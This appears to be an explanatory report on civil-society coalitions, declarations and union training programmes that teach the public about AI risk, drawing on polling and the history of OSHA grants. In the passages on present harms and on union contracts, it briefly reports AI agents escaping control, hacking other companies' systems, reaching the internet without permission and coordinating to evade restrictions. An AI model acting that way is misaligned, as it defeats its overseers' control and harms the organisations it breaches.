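# Civil-society coalitions for public education about AI risk

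## What these coalitions are and what the public already thinks

A civil-society coalition for public education about AI risk is an alliance of unions, libraries, universities, faith groups or community organisations that teaches people about the possible harms of artificial intelligence. Its members work together on this one matter but keep their separate aims. A union wants to protect its members' jobs, a library wants to serve its visitors, and a group of AI safety researchers may worry mostly about disasters that have not happened yet. They cooperate because the researchers know the subject but reach few people, while the union and the library have large audiences and usually nobody on staff who can explain how people might lose control of an AI system. Most of the AI cases date from 2025 and 2026.

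### What "AI risk" covers

AI risk means the possible harms of AI, from fraudulent phone calls to human extinction. Some of these harms are already happening. In August 2025 the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and the lawsuit that followed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found almost no search interest in "AI regulation" until stories of that kind appeared.

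Other harm comes from people who misuse AI on purpose. For example, scammers clone a child's voice, call the parents and ask for money. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, used that example to explain AI worries to Americans. Loss of control is harder to illustrate because it has not happened on any large scale. In one version, governments and companies hand major decisions to AI systems, one after another, until the systems run things that affect millions of people and nobody can take the decisions back.

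Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### Education, training, advocacy and consultation

Public education teaches people about a subject so that they can form and voice a view. Training in AI use aims more narrowly to teach people to write better prompts or check answers. "AI literacy" covers how AI works, how to use it and how to judge its output, but a literacy course may not cover risk at all.

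People can use AI regularly without feeling they understand it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* summarises a 2025 global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which two thirds of respondents said they used AI regularly. About half did not feel they understood it, or knew when and how others were using it, and only two in five had received any training. Three in five still said they could use it effectively.

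Advocacy seeks a particular law or policy. In a public consultation, an authority asks people what they think and, ideally, considers their answers.

In practice these activities overlap. A lesson on spotting a cloned voice is both training and risk education, and a citizens' panel has to teach its members about a subject before it can usefully ask for their views. A union that explains automation to its members generally plans to bargain over it next. Advocacy is the hardest to separate from education. Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, and he and his colleagues write openly about mobilising the public and creating "policy demand". They ran a message test that ranked arguments by how likely people said they were to sign a petition or contact a representative after hearing them. That ranking is useful to a campaign but is a poor measure of education,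 since a message can get a signature without teaching the signer anything. A campaigner could fairly reply that learning about a danger does people little good if they hear nothing about what they might do.

Some evidence suggests that worry about AI does not rise with knowledge of it. In the Clearer Thinking study, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, and how much they said they knew about AI did not predict how worried they were (the rank correlation was -0.06, close to zero). Travis M. also tested for a curved relationship and found none. Participants judged their own knowledge, and only one claimed to have none and only ten claimed to be experts, so the study cannot rule out an effect at the extremes. Still, an organiser who expects a good course to leave its audience more worried may be hoping to persuade them, and should probably be open about that aim.

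### Who does what, and where people drop out

The convener is the organisation that starts a coalition, drafts its common text and usually pays for it. The host is a trusted local body, such as a library branch or a union local, that supplies the room and the audience. The trainer teaches, and may be a librarian, a shop steward, an academic or a volunteer whom the convener has prepared. One body can fill several roles, but when different bodies fill them, their priorities can differ. For example, a convener that started the coalition out of fear of catastrophic risk may find that the host's regulars mainly want to know about scam calls.

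Whatever its subject, a coalition's effect depends on organisations joining and on people attending, learning something, remembering it and acting on it. People drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose a union with 100,000 members joins and 1,000 of them attend a session. Of those, 500 learn something new, 250 still remember it six months later, and 25 act on it. The figures are invented, and a real union might do much better or worse, but a convener who says the coalition "reaches" 100,000 people is only counting the union's members.

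By the same arithmetic, doubling the share who remember raises the final number as much as doubling attendance, and may cost less. "Acting" also includes more than signing petitions, such as hanging up on a cloned voice or asking an employer what its new software records. The calculation leaves out everyone the 1,000 people talk to afterwards, and the main theoretical argument for these coalitions concerns those conversations.

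### Why conveners look for trusted intermediaries

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through a presidential campaign, interviewing the same people repeatedly. Few voters changed sides, and conversation seemed to influence their decisions more than radio or newspapers did. The researchers proposed a "two-step flow": opinion leaders, who follow the news closely, pick up ideas from the media and pass them on to friends, relatives and workmates who follow it less. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in a 1955 book about women in Decatur, Illinois, which covered shopping, fashion and films as well as public affairs. They found opinion leaders at every social level, and women who led opinion on one subject did not necessarily lead it on another.

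Trippenbach and colleagues use this work to explain why expert warnings about extinction have not started a mass movement. They argue that people take their views more from those around them than from arguments. They cite Siciński (1963) and Norris and Curtice (2008), who replicated the finding in other countries, and Choi (2015), who updated it for digital media. Other later research narrowed the theory. Studies of how news spreads, from about 1960 on, found that most people hear of big events directly from the media. People seem to pass on interpretations of the news more than the news itself.

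The theory is encouraging for AI coalitions, but it supports less than conveners might like. An opinion leader in Lazarsfeld's sense is somebody you know, such as a shop steward or a fellow parishioner. A national federation's logo on a leaflet does not fit that description, and neither the Ohio nor the Decatur study tested whether trust in an institution works the same way. The Decatur result also leaves open whether a steward whom members trust about wages would influence their views on superintelligence.

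The more practical reason for going through intermediaries is that the public has little trust in the obvious alternatives. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

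### How worried people are

The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% of respondents worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships between people. Only 31% felt confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average. Among parents, 52% disliked the idea of their child befriending an AI, and 69% disliked the idea of their child having a romance with one.

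The Seismic Foundation has a stake in these results. The press release for its survey report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), advertises the five groups of people closest to taking civic action on AI. But the figures are roughly in line with other polling. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year found 71% of Americans concerned that AI would put too many people permanently out of work. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 study of 25 countries, also found that concern outweighed excitement.

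Around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about jobs. This seems to weaken the case for Seismic's conclusion that campaigners should talk about jobs and children and avoid extinction. But people also tend to think catastrophe is unlikely, which makes the worry easy to put aside.

The best figures for 2026 come from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) is based on a survey of 3,488 adults in late June. Both Pew and Gallup have asked the same questions for several years.

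| Share of US adults | Pollster | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 37% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | Pew Research Center | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| The same, ages 50–64 | Pew Research Center | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
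| The same, ages 18–29 | Gallup | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

The national average for worry in Pew's series jumped between 2021 and 2023 and has hardly moved since, so headlines about soaring worry are about half right. Gallup's 2026 figure only returns to its 2023 level. Within Pew's average, young people have become much more worried, while people aged 50 to 64 have become less so. Samples within a single age group are small enough for a few points to be noise, but the steady fall from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 is probably real. A coalition that plans its sessions around anxious older people and relaxed younger ones is relying on outdated information.

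More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs. Pew Research Center found that 71% expect this over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expect it over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Even so, about half of US adults now use chatbots, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

People also express worry about control when pollsters ask about it. In an autumn poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the survey organisation NORC, 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

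### How much it matters to them

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the issues they care about. For AI, it has mostly stayed low even though worry is high. Respondents to the Seismic survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

How low AI ranks among public concerns depends heavily on the question. When pollsters ask people to name problems from memory, few mention AI. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 poll, Americans could list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year, and AI did not make the top ten. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks a similar open question monthly. Between April and September 2026, "advancement of computers/technology" never passed 1%, and AI had no category of its own. Some worry about AI may be counted in other categories, since a person afraid of losing a job to AI could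 well answer "unemployment".

Far more voters pick AI when pollsters read out a list of issues. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters in October 2026 wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for Congress, compared with about eight in ten for the cost of living and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran. In the same poll, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, against 85% for the economy, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). A much larger share, 91%, called AI guardrails important in a September Quinnipiac University poll that the EconoTimes article also mentions.

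The best recent figure for opinion outside the United States comes from the research firm Public First, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Asking about the next five years surely raises that share, because people expect AI to become a bigger problem.

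Gallup's monthly series is the only one that repeats the same wording, and it is flat. The questions differ too much between polls for these numbers to show a rise from nothing in December 2025 to 40% by October 2026.

People may worry about AI without ranking it as a top issue partly because they expect it to hurt society more than themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effect on society, but only 35% about its effect on their own lives. About 43% worried more for society than for themselves, while 2.4% worried more for themselves. A local host is in a decent position to close this gap between social and personal concern because it can talk about a particular local hospital or warehouse, though it's unclear whether that would change which issues people rank first.

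Party politics may be starting to matter too. Travis M. found no link between political leaning and overall concern in October 2025. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two studies asked different questions of very different samples, so the split may not be new. Neither party has majority support on AI policy yet, as 51% of adults agreed with neither in Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). That makes a session on AI risk much easier to schedule for a library or congregation with members of both parties.

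## How national alliances agree on a common text

The largest alliances on AI risk each formed around a document that many organisations could sign. An open letter from 2023, a "people's plan" from 2025 and a declaration from 2026 show how organisers get very different groups to agree, and what they leave out to reach agreement.

### Who convenes, and when

The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The TUC's list of signatories includes Amnesty International, the main American union federation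 (the AFL-CIO) and the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the big technology companies.

The AI Now Institute later convened an alliance in the United States. Its co-director, Sarah Myers West, has said that the institute and others anticipated the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and brought a group together around an alternative. More than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025, the day before the administration published its own. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *People's AI Action Plan*, now gives the membership as more than 130.

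The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, convened the alliance behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The institute was already known for a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

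The British letter and the People's plan both responded to a government event with a fixed date. The date gave reporters a reason to cover them, but it probably left little time to recruit anyone who didn't already agree. The Future of Life Institute had no such deadline and took months.

### Drafting a text that rivals can sign

Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes how the institute did this. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, invited people himself. He and his colleagues spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped with the drafting. They also held a trial meeting in Manhattan, to which Tegmark invited Joe Allen, a former correspondent for *War Room*, the show of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Approaching a large union and the populist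 right early makes sense, since the alliance could hardly have claimed to span American politics if either had refused.

About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, and the meeting's rules kept the guest list private. Secrecy like this lets a union leader hear out a conservative broadcaster without first having to justify it to the union's members, but it also means outsiders can't tell who objected to what.

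The Future of Life Institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry to the meeting. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that companies' views come to dominate any such event because the companies are large and have money. The institute also had staff whose job was to build relationships with outside groups. Its web page for the meeting lists a labour outreach organiser and a liaison for American faith groups, who is a moral theologian.

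*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that participants wrote the coalition's text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Even the least popular position received 94% approval. This probably reflects careful drafting as much as agreement, because a convener can drop a divisive item before the vote.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings, and several features make it easy to sign. The preamble, which has the angriest language, carries only the institute's name. Many principles are general enough to suit opposite programmes. People with opposing views on taxes, for example, can agree that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly". Each constituency also gets something of its own. Churches and parents' groups get principles on family, faith communities and children,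 opponents of monopoly get one on monopolies, and the institute gets a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe.

The 33 principles don't mention policing, immigration, racial discrimination or pollution from data centres, which feature heavily in the British letter or the People's plan. A text that included these subjects would probably have lost either Bannon or the Progressive Democrats of America, who both signed. The principles also don't use the word "extinction", although the convener has warned about risks on that scale for a decade.

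| | Bletchley letter (2023) | People's AI Action Plan (2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveners | TUC, Connected by Data, Open Rights Group | AI Now Institute with other groups | Future of Life Institute |
| Size | Over 100 organisations and individuals | Over 90 organisations at launch, later over 130 | 313 organisations and 908 individuals |
| Signatories | Unions, human rights and digital rights groups, academics | Unions, consumer, racial justice, climate and anti-monopoly groups | Unions, Christian and interfaith groups, parents, conservatives, progressives, AI researchers |
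| Main harms | Dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, police surveillance | Harm to workers, patients and children, use in policing and immigration, pollution | Loss of control, concentrated power, harm to children, compulsive use |
| Main demand | A say for the people most exposed to AI | Policy that puts the public ahead of company profits | 33 principles, including a conditional ban on superintelligence |

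The People's plan covers many issues but draws mostly on one side of politics. In the AI Now Institute's announcement, nurses, environmentalists and consumer advocates each attack the technology companies for their own reasons, and nobody mentions superintelligence. The declaration draws on a wider political range but covers fewer issues. It is hard to see how one text could combine its political range with the plan's range of issues.

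Some organizations belong to both alliances, including the American Federation of Teachers and the consumer group Public Citizen, which signed both texts. The New Orleans page also lists staff from at least five other members of the People's plan, including the campaign group Ekō and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, though attending a meeting shows much less commitment than signing a text.

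The Future of Life Institute also tested its principles on the public. In February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting, the firm Tavern Research polled 1,004 likely voters. Asked to choose, 80% wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% wanted fast, lightly regulated AI. That result is less impressive than it looks, because few people would pick "lightly regulated" over human control. The finding that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe is better evidence, because that is the declaration's most demanding principle. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* website also reports that fast development did not win a majority of either Trump or Harris voters on any issue in the poll.

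### What a signature commits an organisation to

Signing formally commits an organisation to almost nothing. Signatories to the declaration "agree with the spirit" of its principles. None of the three texts requires a signatory to pay anything, change its own policy or inform its members.

A list of signatories can mislead readers about who supports a text and how fully. When the institute announced the declaration, it told journalists that the AFL-CIO had signed, and later had to correct this. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, which also attached its own statement below the main text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The statement supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the five headings by name, but does not go through the 33 principles under them. It then adds eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say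 for workers in AI research, and objects to the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. It is unclear whether the Tech Institute would campaign for a ban on superintelligence. The federation itself had signed the British letter in 2023, so unions are willing to sign in their own name when a text sticks to their members' concerns.

The People's plan is an even looser agreement. Its founding statement leaves "concrete pathways" to the member organisations' separate work. For example, the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes monopolies, used the launch to press for economic fairness and warn about Big Tech in *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan*. This arrangement spares members a long argument over details, but it leaves a union officer who wants to explain the plan at a branch meeting without a common policy to present.

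In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published 23 principles for beneficial AI after a conference at Asilomar in California. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them, and all three went on to lead companies competing to build the most powerful systems. Musk also signed the 2023 call for a pause and then started an AI company, xAI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, told Nguyen that former colleagues now run corporations that are racing their rivals and answering to shareholders. Industry was excluded from New Orleans partly because of that history, but the signatories soon included Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

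Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could press lawmakers about child safety on its own, but that they could ignore it more easily than they could ignore several unions acting with religious organisations and some political opponents. On this view, a joint statement is an effective warning to politicians even if its signatories agree on little else. It may also protect a local union officer or pastor from criticism for raising the subject, although no one appears to have measured this effect.

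### Present harms or catastrophic risk first

The three alliances disagree most about which risks should come first. The British letter accused the government of being "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks. It said that AI was already harming millions of people, for example when an algorithm fired them or a lender profiled them by postcode. It also objected that the companies building the most advanced systems were helping to write the rules. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

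Their best argument comes near the end of the letter, where they say that work on present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". A state that cannot find out why an automated benefits system rejected someone is unlikely to manage an AI system far more intelligent than its inspectors. Work on present harms also produces cases that people can check and laws that help people even if no catastrophe occurs.

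Groups that put catastrophic risk first base their case on the fact that some harms can't be undone. A court can compensate a worker whom an algorithm wrongly dismissed, but it could do little about a permanent loss of human control. Javorsky said she kept hearing in New Orleans that people would lose "the luxury of debating" everything else if they got this wrong. The argument is strong if the probability of catastrophe is more than tiny. But it doesn't establish that probability, and someone could use the same reasoning to put almost any imagined disaster at the top of the list.

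Evidence about the probability has changed since 2023. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, Sanders's Senate office pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. It also cited more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that had reached the internet without permission and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but it would now be odd to call loss of control "remote". They also make the two camps' concerns harder to separate, because an AI that breaks into a company's systems is already causing harm.

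Some critics argue that talk of doom is a form of hype because it makes the industry's products sound very powerful. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as one side of an emerging political debate. The charge may be fair to some companies, but it doesn't fit the Future of Life Institute well, since the declaration would ban the industry's most ambitious product and allow criminal penalties for executives. Dawn reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have attacked the institute's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation. They would probably not do so if they saw it as free advertising.

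The remaining disagreement is mostly about scarce attention. Survey experiments have found that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. But at a two-day summit, time spent on superintelligence leaves less for hiring software, and the British signatories had good reason to object to being excluded. Foundations and ministers also have limited time and money.

The two camps, usually called "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety", can often support the same policies. Independent testing, legal liability and honest statements about what a system can do would help with both a harmful chatbot and a dangerous autonomous agent. The campaign group Demand Progress, whose education fund belongs to the People's plan, sent its AI adviser to New Orleans. His entry on the meeting page describes the tension between the camps as "counterproductive for both sides". That is probably right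 for liability law, but less clearly so for a ban on superintelligence, where a group focused on present harms would have to spend time and goodwill on something its members have never asked for.

### Where agreement ended

The Future of Life Institute gathered the declaration's supporters in public at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists speakers from several unions, along with politicians of both parties, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Several hundred people attended, according to a New York Times report cited in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

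Sanders and Bannon, the two best-known speakers, both attacked the power of the technology companies and wanted much stricter control of AI, but they disagreed about China. Sanders asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He had been working toward this since at least April, when he brought together American and Chinese researchers, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Bannon wanted to "quarantine" all of AI from the Chinese Communist Party. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that in practice this meant denying China American chips and technology.

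These policies conflict because Beijing has less reason to sign a treaty with a government that is trying to cut it off, and because a treaty would need the sort of contact that Bannon wants to end. Someone on Bannon's side could reply that a China short of chips would fall behind and have more reason to bargain. Sanders could answer that China would build its own chips.

The declaration's signatories want superintelligence prohibited, but the text doesn't specify who should impose the ban, and it mentions neither China nor a treaty. An American ban wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory, so anyone who takes the principle seriously has to choose a policy towards China, and the alliance had never had to agree on one. The omission also leaves the declaration open to its opponents' favourite objection. The AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist* records a 2025 prediction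 by Amba Kak, the institute's other co-director, that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the answer would be "But what about China?"

The speakers also disagreed about whether to go through Congress. Sanders and Casar had a bill, while Bannon said that Congress would take too long and that the president should act alone. This disagreement is a serious problem for lobbyists, but a teacher could make good use of it, since a class can hear the case for a treaty and the case for a cut-off without having to choose one.

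### How much teaching followed

The three alliances have generated plenty of publicity but very little that looks like public education. None of their launch announcements mentions a course or a toolkit for the signatories' members. The British conveners spoke at an AI and Society Forum in London on 31 October 2023, though, the day after they released their letter, according to the programme note in Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The People's plan came with a joint statement, a website and a call with reporters. The Washington assembly was mainly lobbying. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) gives its purpose as convincing Congress to work faster, and several speakers had the midterm elections in mind.

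The most expensive campaign is "Protect What's Human", a series of advertisements that the Future of Life Institute launched in February 2026. Hardin puts its budget at up to $8 million and lists five states: Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. About 30 million people live there, so the institute could spend a little over 25 cents per person. That may be enough to make some people notice an issue, but an advertisement can't answer questions, and the institute designed this campaign to win support for regulation.

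The nearest thing to a course came from a separate arrangement. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The training could be very useful to a counsellor whose caller has become attached to a chatbot, but it is for professionals and reaches the public only through the people who call.

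This is a little surprising, because the New Orleans meeting included both people who could teach the public about AI and organisations that could host them. The guests included a co-founder of CivAI, a non-profit that shows people what AI can do through live software demonstrations, and the director of the Young People's Alliance, which organises students on 55 campuses. An organiser from Torchbearer Community was already teaching local groups in Massachusetts about AI. A convener could have paired the demonstrators with the unions and churches and asked each signatory to host one session. Signing would then have required more work, and the list would surely have fewer than 313 signatories.

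Some signatories run their own education programs. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, trains its members in AI through an academy it announced in 2025, months before it signed the declaration.

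## Unions: teaching members through bargaining and union schools

A union that has signed a declaration on AI can also teach its members about AI, because it already has most of what a course needs. It knows who its members are and where they work, and its stewards, who represent their colleagues to management, see many of them every day. Some contracts also require the employer to pay for training time, so stewards can teach during working hours, whereas a library usually has to attract people in the evening.

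Members also have a strong reason to learn about AI when their union is about to bargain over it, a motive few public courses can offer. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their pay depended on what language models could do, and they voted on the resulting contract. Under it, studios cannot make writers use AI software and must tell them when material they are given came from AI.

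In return, a union wants teaching that helps it bargain and a say in what outsiders tell its members. It often wants money too, because a steward can't handle grievances while running a class. An AI safety group that offers only a talk on human extinction meets none of these needs, and is much more likely to be invited if it can also explain what a new scheduling system records about each worker.

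Unions have limited reach, however. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to one, and the members who come to courses tend to hold a union post already.

### When the government paid: the New Directions grants

The best precedent for AI teaching through unions is an American programme on workplace hazards. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, began its "New Directions" grants, which paid unions, universities, business associations and other non-profits to teach people about dangers at work. According to GAO's *How OSHA Monitors and Controls Its New Directions Program* (1984), a review by Congress's audit office, 188 organisations received about $65.6 million up to 1984 (well over $200 million in today's money). Unions got 47% of it. The National Cancer Institute contributed $14.1 million, presumably because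 some of the worst workplace hazards cause cancer.

OSHA wanted each organisation it funded to keep teaching permanently. A newcomer could get up to $50,000 for a year of planning, and an established organisation could get support for up to five years. *Susan Harwood Training Grant Program*, OSHA's own short history, explains that grantees had to pay a larger share of the cost each year until they could fund the work themselves. About 64% of the money went on salaries and benefits. In the 1984 round, OSHA's regional offices marked down applicants who planned to rely on outside contractors, whose expertise would leave with them when the grant ended.

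Many grantees trained people who then taught others. In 1998, for example, OSHA gave a Massachusetts coalition $468,000 to run a network of 18 local safety committees. The committees would instruct trainers, who would then teach 3,608 temporary workers, immigrants and teenagers about their rights. The grant came to about $130 per person, and a federal agency would have struggled to find these people by itself.

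According to the GAO's figures, the funding peaked in 1981, the year Ronald Reagan became president, and had fallen by two thirds by 1984.

| Fiscal year | Total grants | Share to unions | Share to educational institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $6.7 million | 40% | 39% |
| 1980 | $15.2 million | 40% | 32% |
| 1981 | $19.4 million | 42% | 33% |
| 1982 | $9.6 million | 54% | 20% |
| 1983 | $8.4 million | 60% | 21% |
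| 1984 | $6.4 million | 60% | 16% |

Unions lost about half of their funding between 1981 and 1984, while educational institutions lost 84% of theirs. In October 1983 OSHA also stopped taking new applications from universities and community groups unless they joined a consortium with a union or an employers' body. A coalition that relies on a university for teaching and a government for funding could lose both within a few years.

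Some of the capacity survived, though. OSHA says that many of the original grantees still teach safety courses, but doesn't say how many. The agency restructured the grants in 1990 for lack of funds, and in 1997 renamed them after Susan Harwood, a former OSHA official. Safety+Health's *OSHA awards $10.5 million in safety and health training grants*, published while Thomas Perez was labour secretary (2013 to 2017), reports that the National Council for Occupational Safety and Health received the largest award in that round. It also gives OSHA's estimate that the programme had helped about 2.1 million workers since 1978.

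It is much harder to say whether those workers became safer. Correcting hazards was one of the programme's three official goals, but the GAO was answering a congressman's questions about spending and did not study injuries. It examined 31 grantees and found that they generally did what they had promised. OSHA's inspectors had sat in on courses 17 times and filed 14 reports, all favourable. These reports are weak evidence because OSHA ran and paid for the programme.

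Research on safety training in general is more useful. Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2006 and found that the most hands-on training taught workers about three times as much as lectures and pamphlets did. In 2012 Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials and found strong evidence that training changes how people behave at work, but too little evidence to tell whether it prevents injuries and illness. Given the first result, an AI trainer should probably let people try to fool each other with a cloned voice rather than show them slides about voice cloning.

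The comparison with AI is weak on enforcement. A mill worker who learned in 1980 that cotton dust damages the lungs could ask OSHA to inspect the mill and enforce a legal limit, but a warehouse worker who learns that software is setting an unreasonable pace has no AI inspectorate to call. Until there is one, union contracts have to provide much of that protection, which is one reason union courses on AI spend so much time on bargaining.

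### The Workers First Initiative

The AFL-CIO, with 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, launched its "Workers First Initiative on AI" in October 2025. The initiative has eight principles on workers' rights, safety and dignity. The federation also promised "a nationwide education and mobilization program", but its announcement gives no budget, syllabus or enrolment target for the program. The word "mobilization" suggests that members will learn about AI partly so that they will campaign on it. This is normal for a union, but a library that borrowed the materials would need to edit them.

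The regional and national events that followed were mainly for officers and activists. North Shore AFL-CIO's *Workers First Summit on Artificial Intelligence* gives the programme for one in Cleveland, which the local labour federation held with Case Western Reserve University on 20 February 2026. A 25-minute talk covered what AI is, how employers use it, and the harm it does in hiring, surveillance and safety and through job losses. Unions for actors, communications workers and nurses then had 40 minutes to describe their own negotiations over AI and share contract language. Other sessions covered schools, the hotel industry and state legislation. A national summit followed in March.

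Penn State's labour school, which teaches trade unionists, held a similar one-day conference with the Pennsylvania AFL-CIO on 15 May. Penn State's *What Union Leaders Need to Know about Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 60 people, including leaders from twelve international unions, paid $100 each to attend. Speakers tried to "demystify" AI, and front-line workers described how it was affecting their jobs. The two workshops covered contract language and how to involve members. The school had already run three webinars for healthcare union leaders and planned to extend them to all unions.

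Under this model, the 60 leaders teach the rest of the 15 million workers. If each leader ran a session for 30 members, the conference would reach 1,800 people. Penn State's report doesn't cover what the participants did afterwards, though a follow-up email asking them would have taken almost no effort. Jodi Forlizzi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ben Begleiter, of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE, were on both programmes, so American unions may have only a small circle of people who can teach this subject. If so, a shortage of trainers limits them more than a shortage of willing locals.

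Neither programme lists catastrophic risk, though union leaders sometimes raise it. At the launch of Workers First, Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's labour federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". But a contract with an employer cannot prevent human extinction, and an officer who has paid $100 for a day of training wants something to use at the next negotiation.

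Part of the subject does fit into a contract, however. AI agents have already exceeded their permissions inside technology companies, and a hospital that uses such agents could face a smaller version of the same problem. A nurses' union has good reason to ask who is responsible when an agent changes a patient's record without permission. It could also demand that nurses not be disciplined for switching an agent off. A lesson on these two points would teach members about loss of control through a problem they might face at work, and it would be easy to add to the existing workshops on contract language.

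### A legal right to training time in Britain

Since 1978, British regulations have given union safety representatives paid time off to train, whoever is in government. American unions mostly lack this advantage. In 2003, Britain gave a similar right to "union learning representatives", who encourage colleagues to take courses of any kind. The Union Learning Fund paid for much of the teaching in England from 1998 until the government ended it in 2021. The cut resembles what happened to New Directions, but the British representatives kept their right to time off.

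The TUC, which coordinated the Bletchley letter, has used this network to teach about AI. In 2021 it published *When AI is the boss*, a guide for workplace representatives about software that hires, rates and dismisses people. In 2024 it published a draft law that would have required employers to consult workers before using AI for high-risk decisions, explain those decisions and let a person review them. The TUC wrote the draft with lawyers and academics and took advice from employers' bodies as well as unions.

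A draft law can be a useful teaching aid because a representative can go through it clause by clause and ask colleagues whether their employer would comply. But this one, like the American courses, covers decisions about workers and leaves out catastrophic risk.

### Whom workers trust

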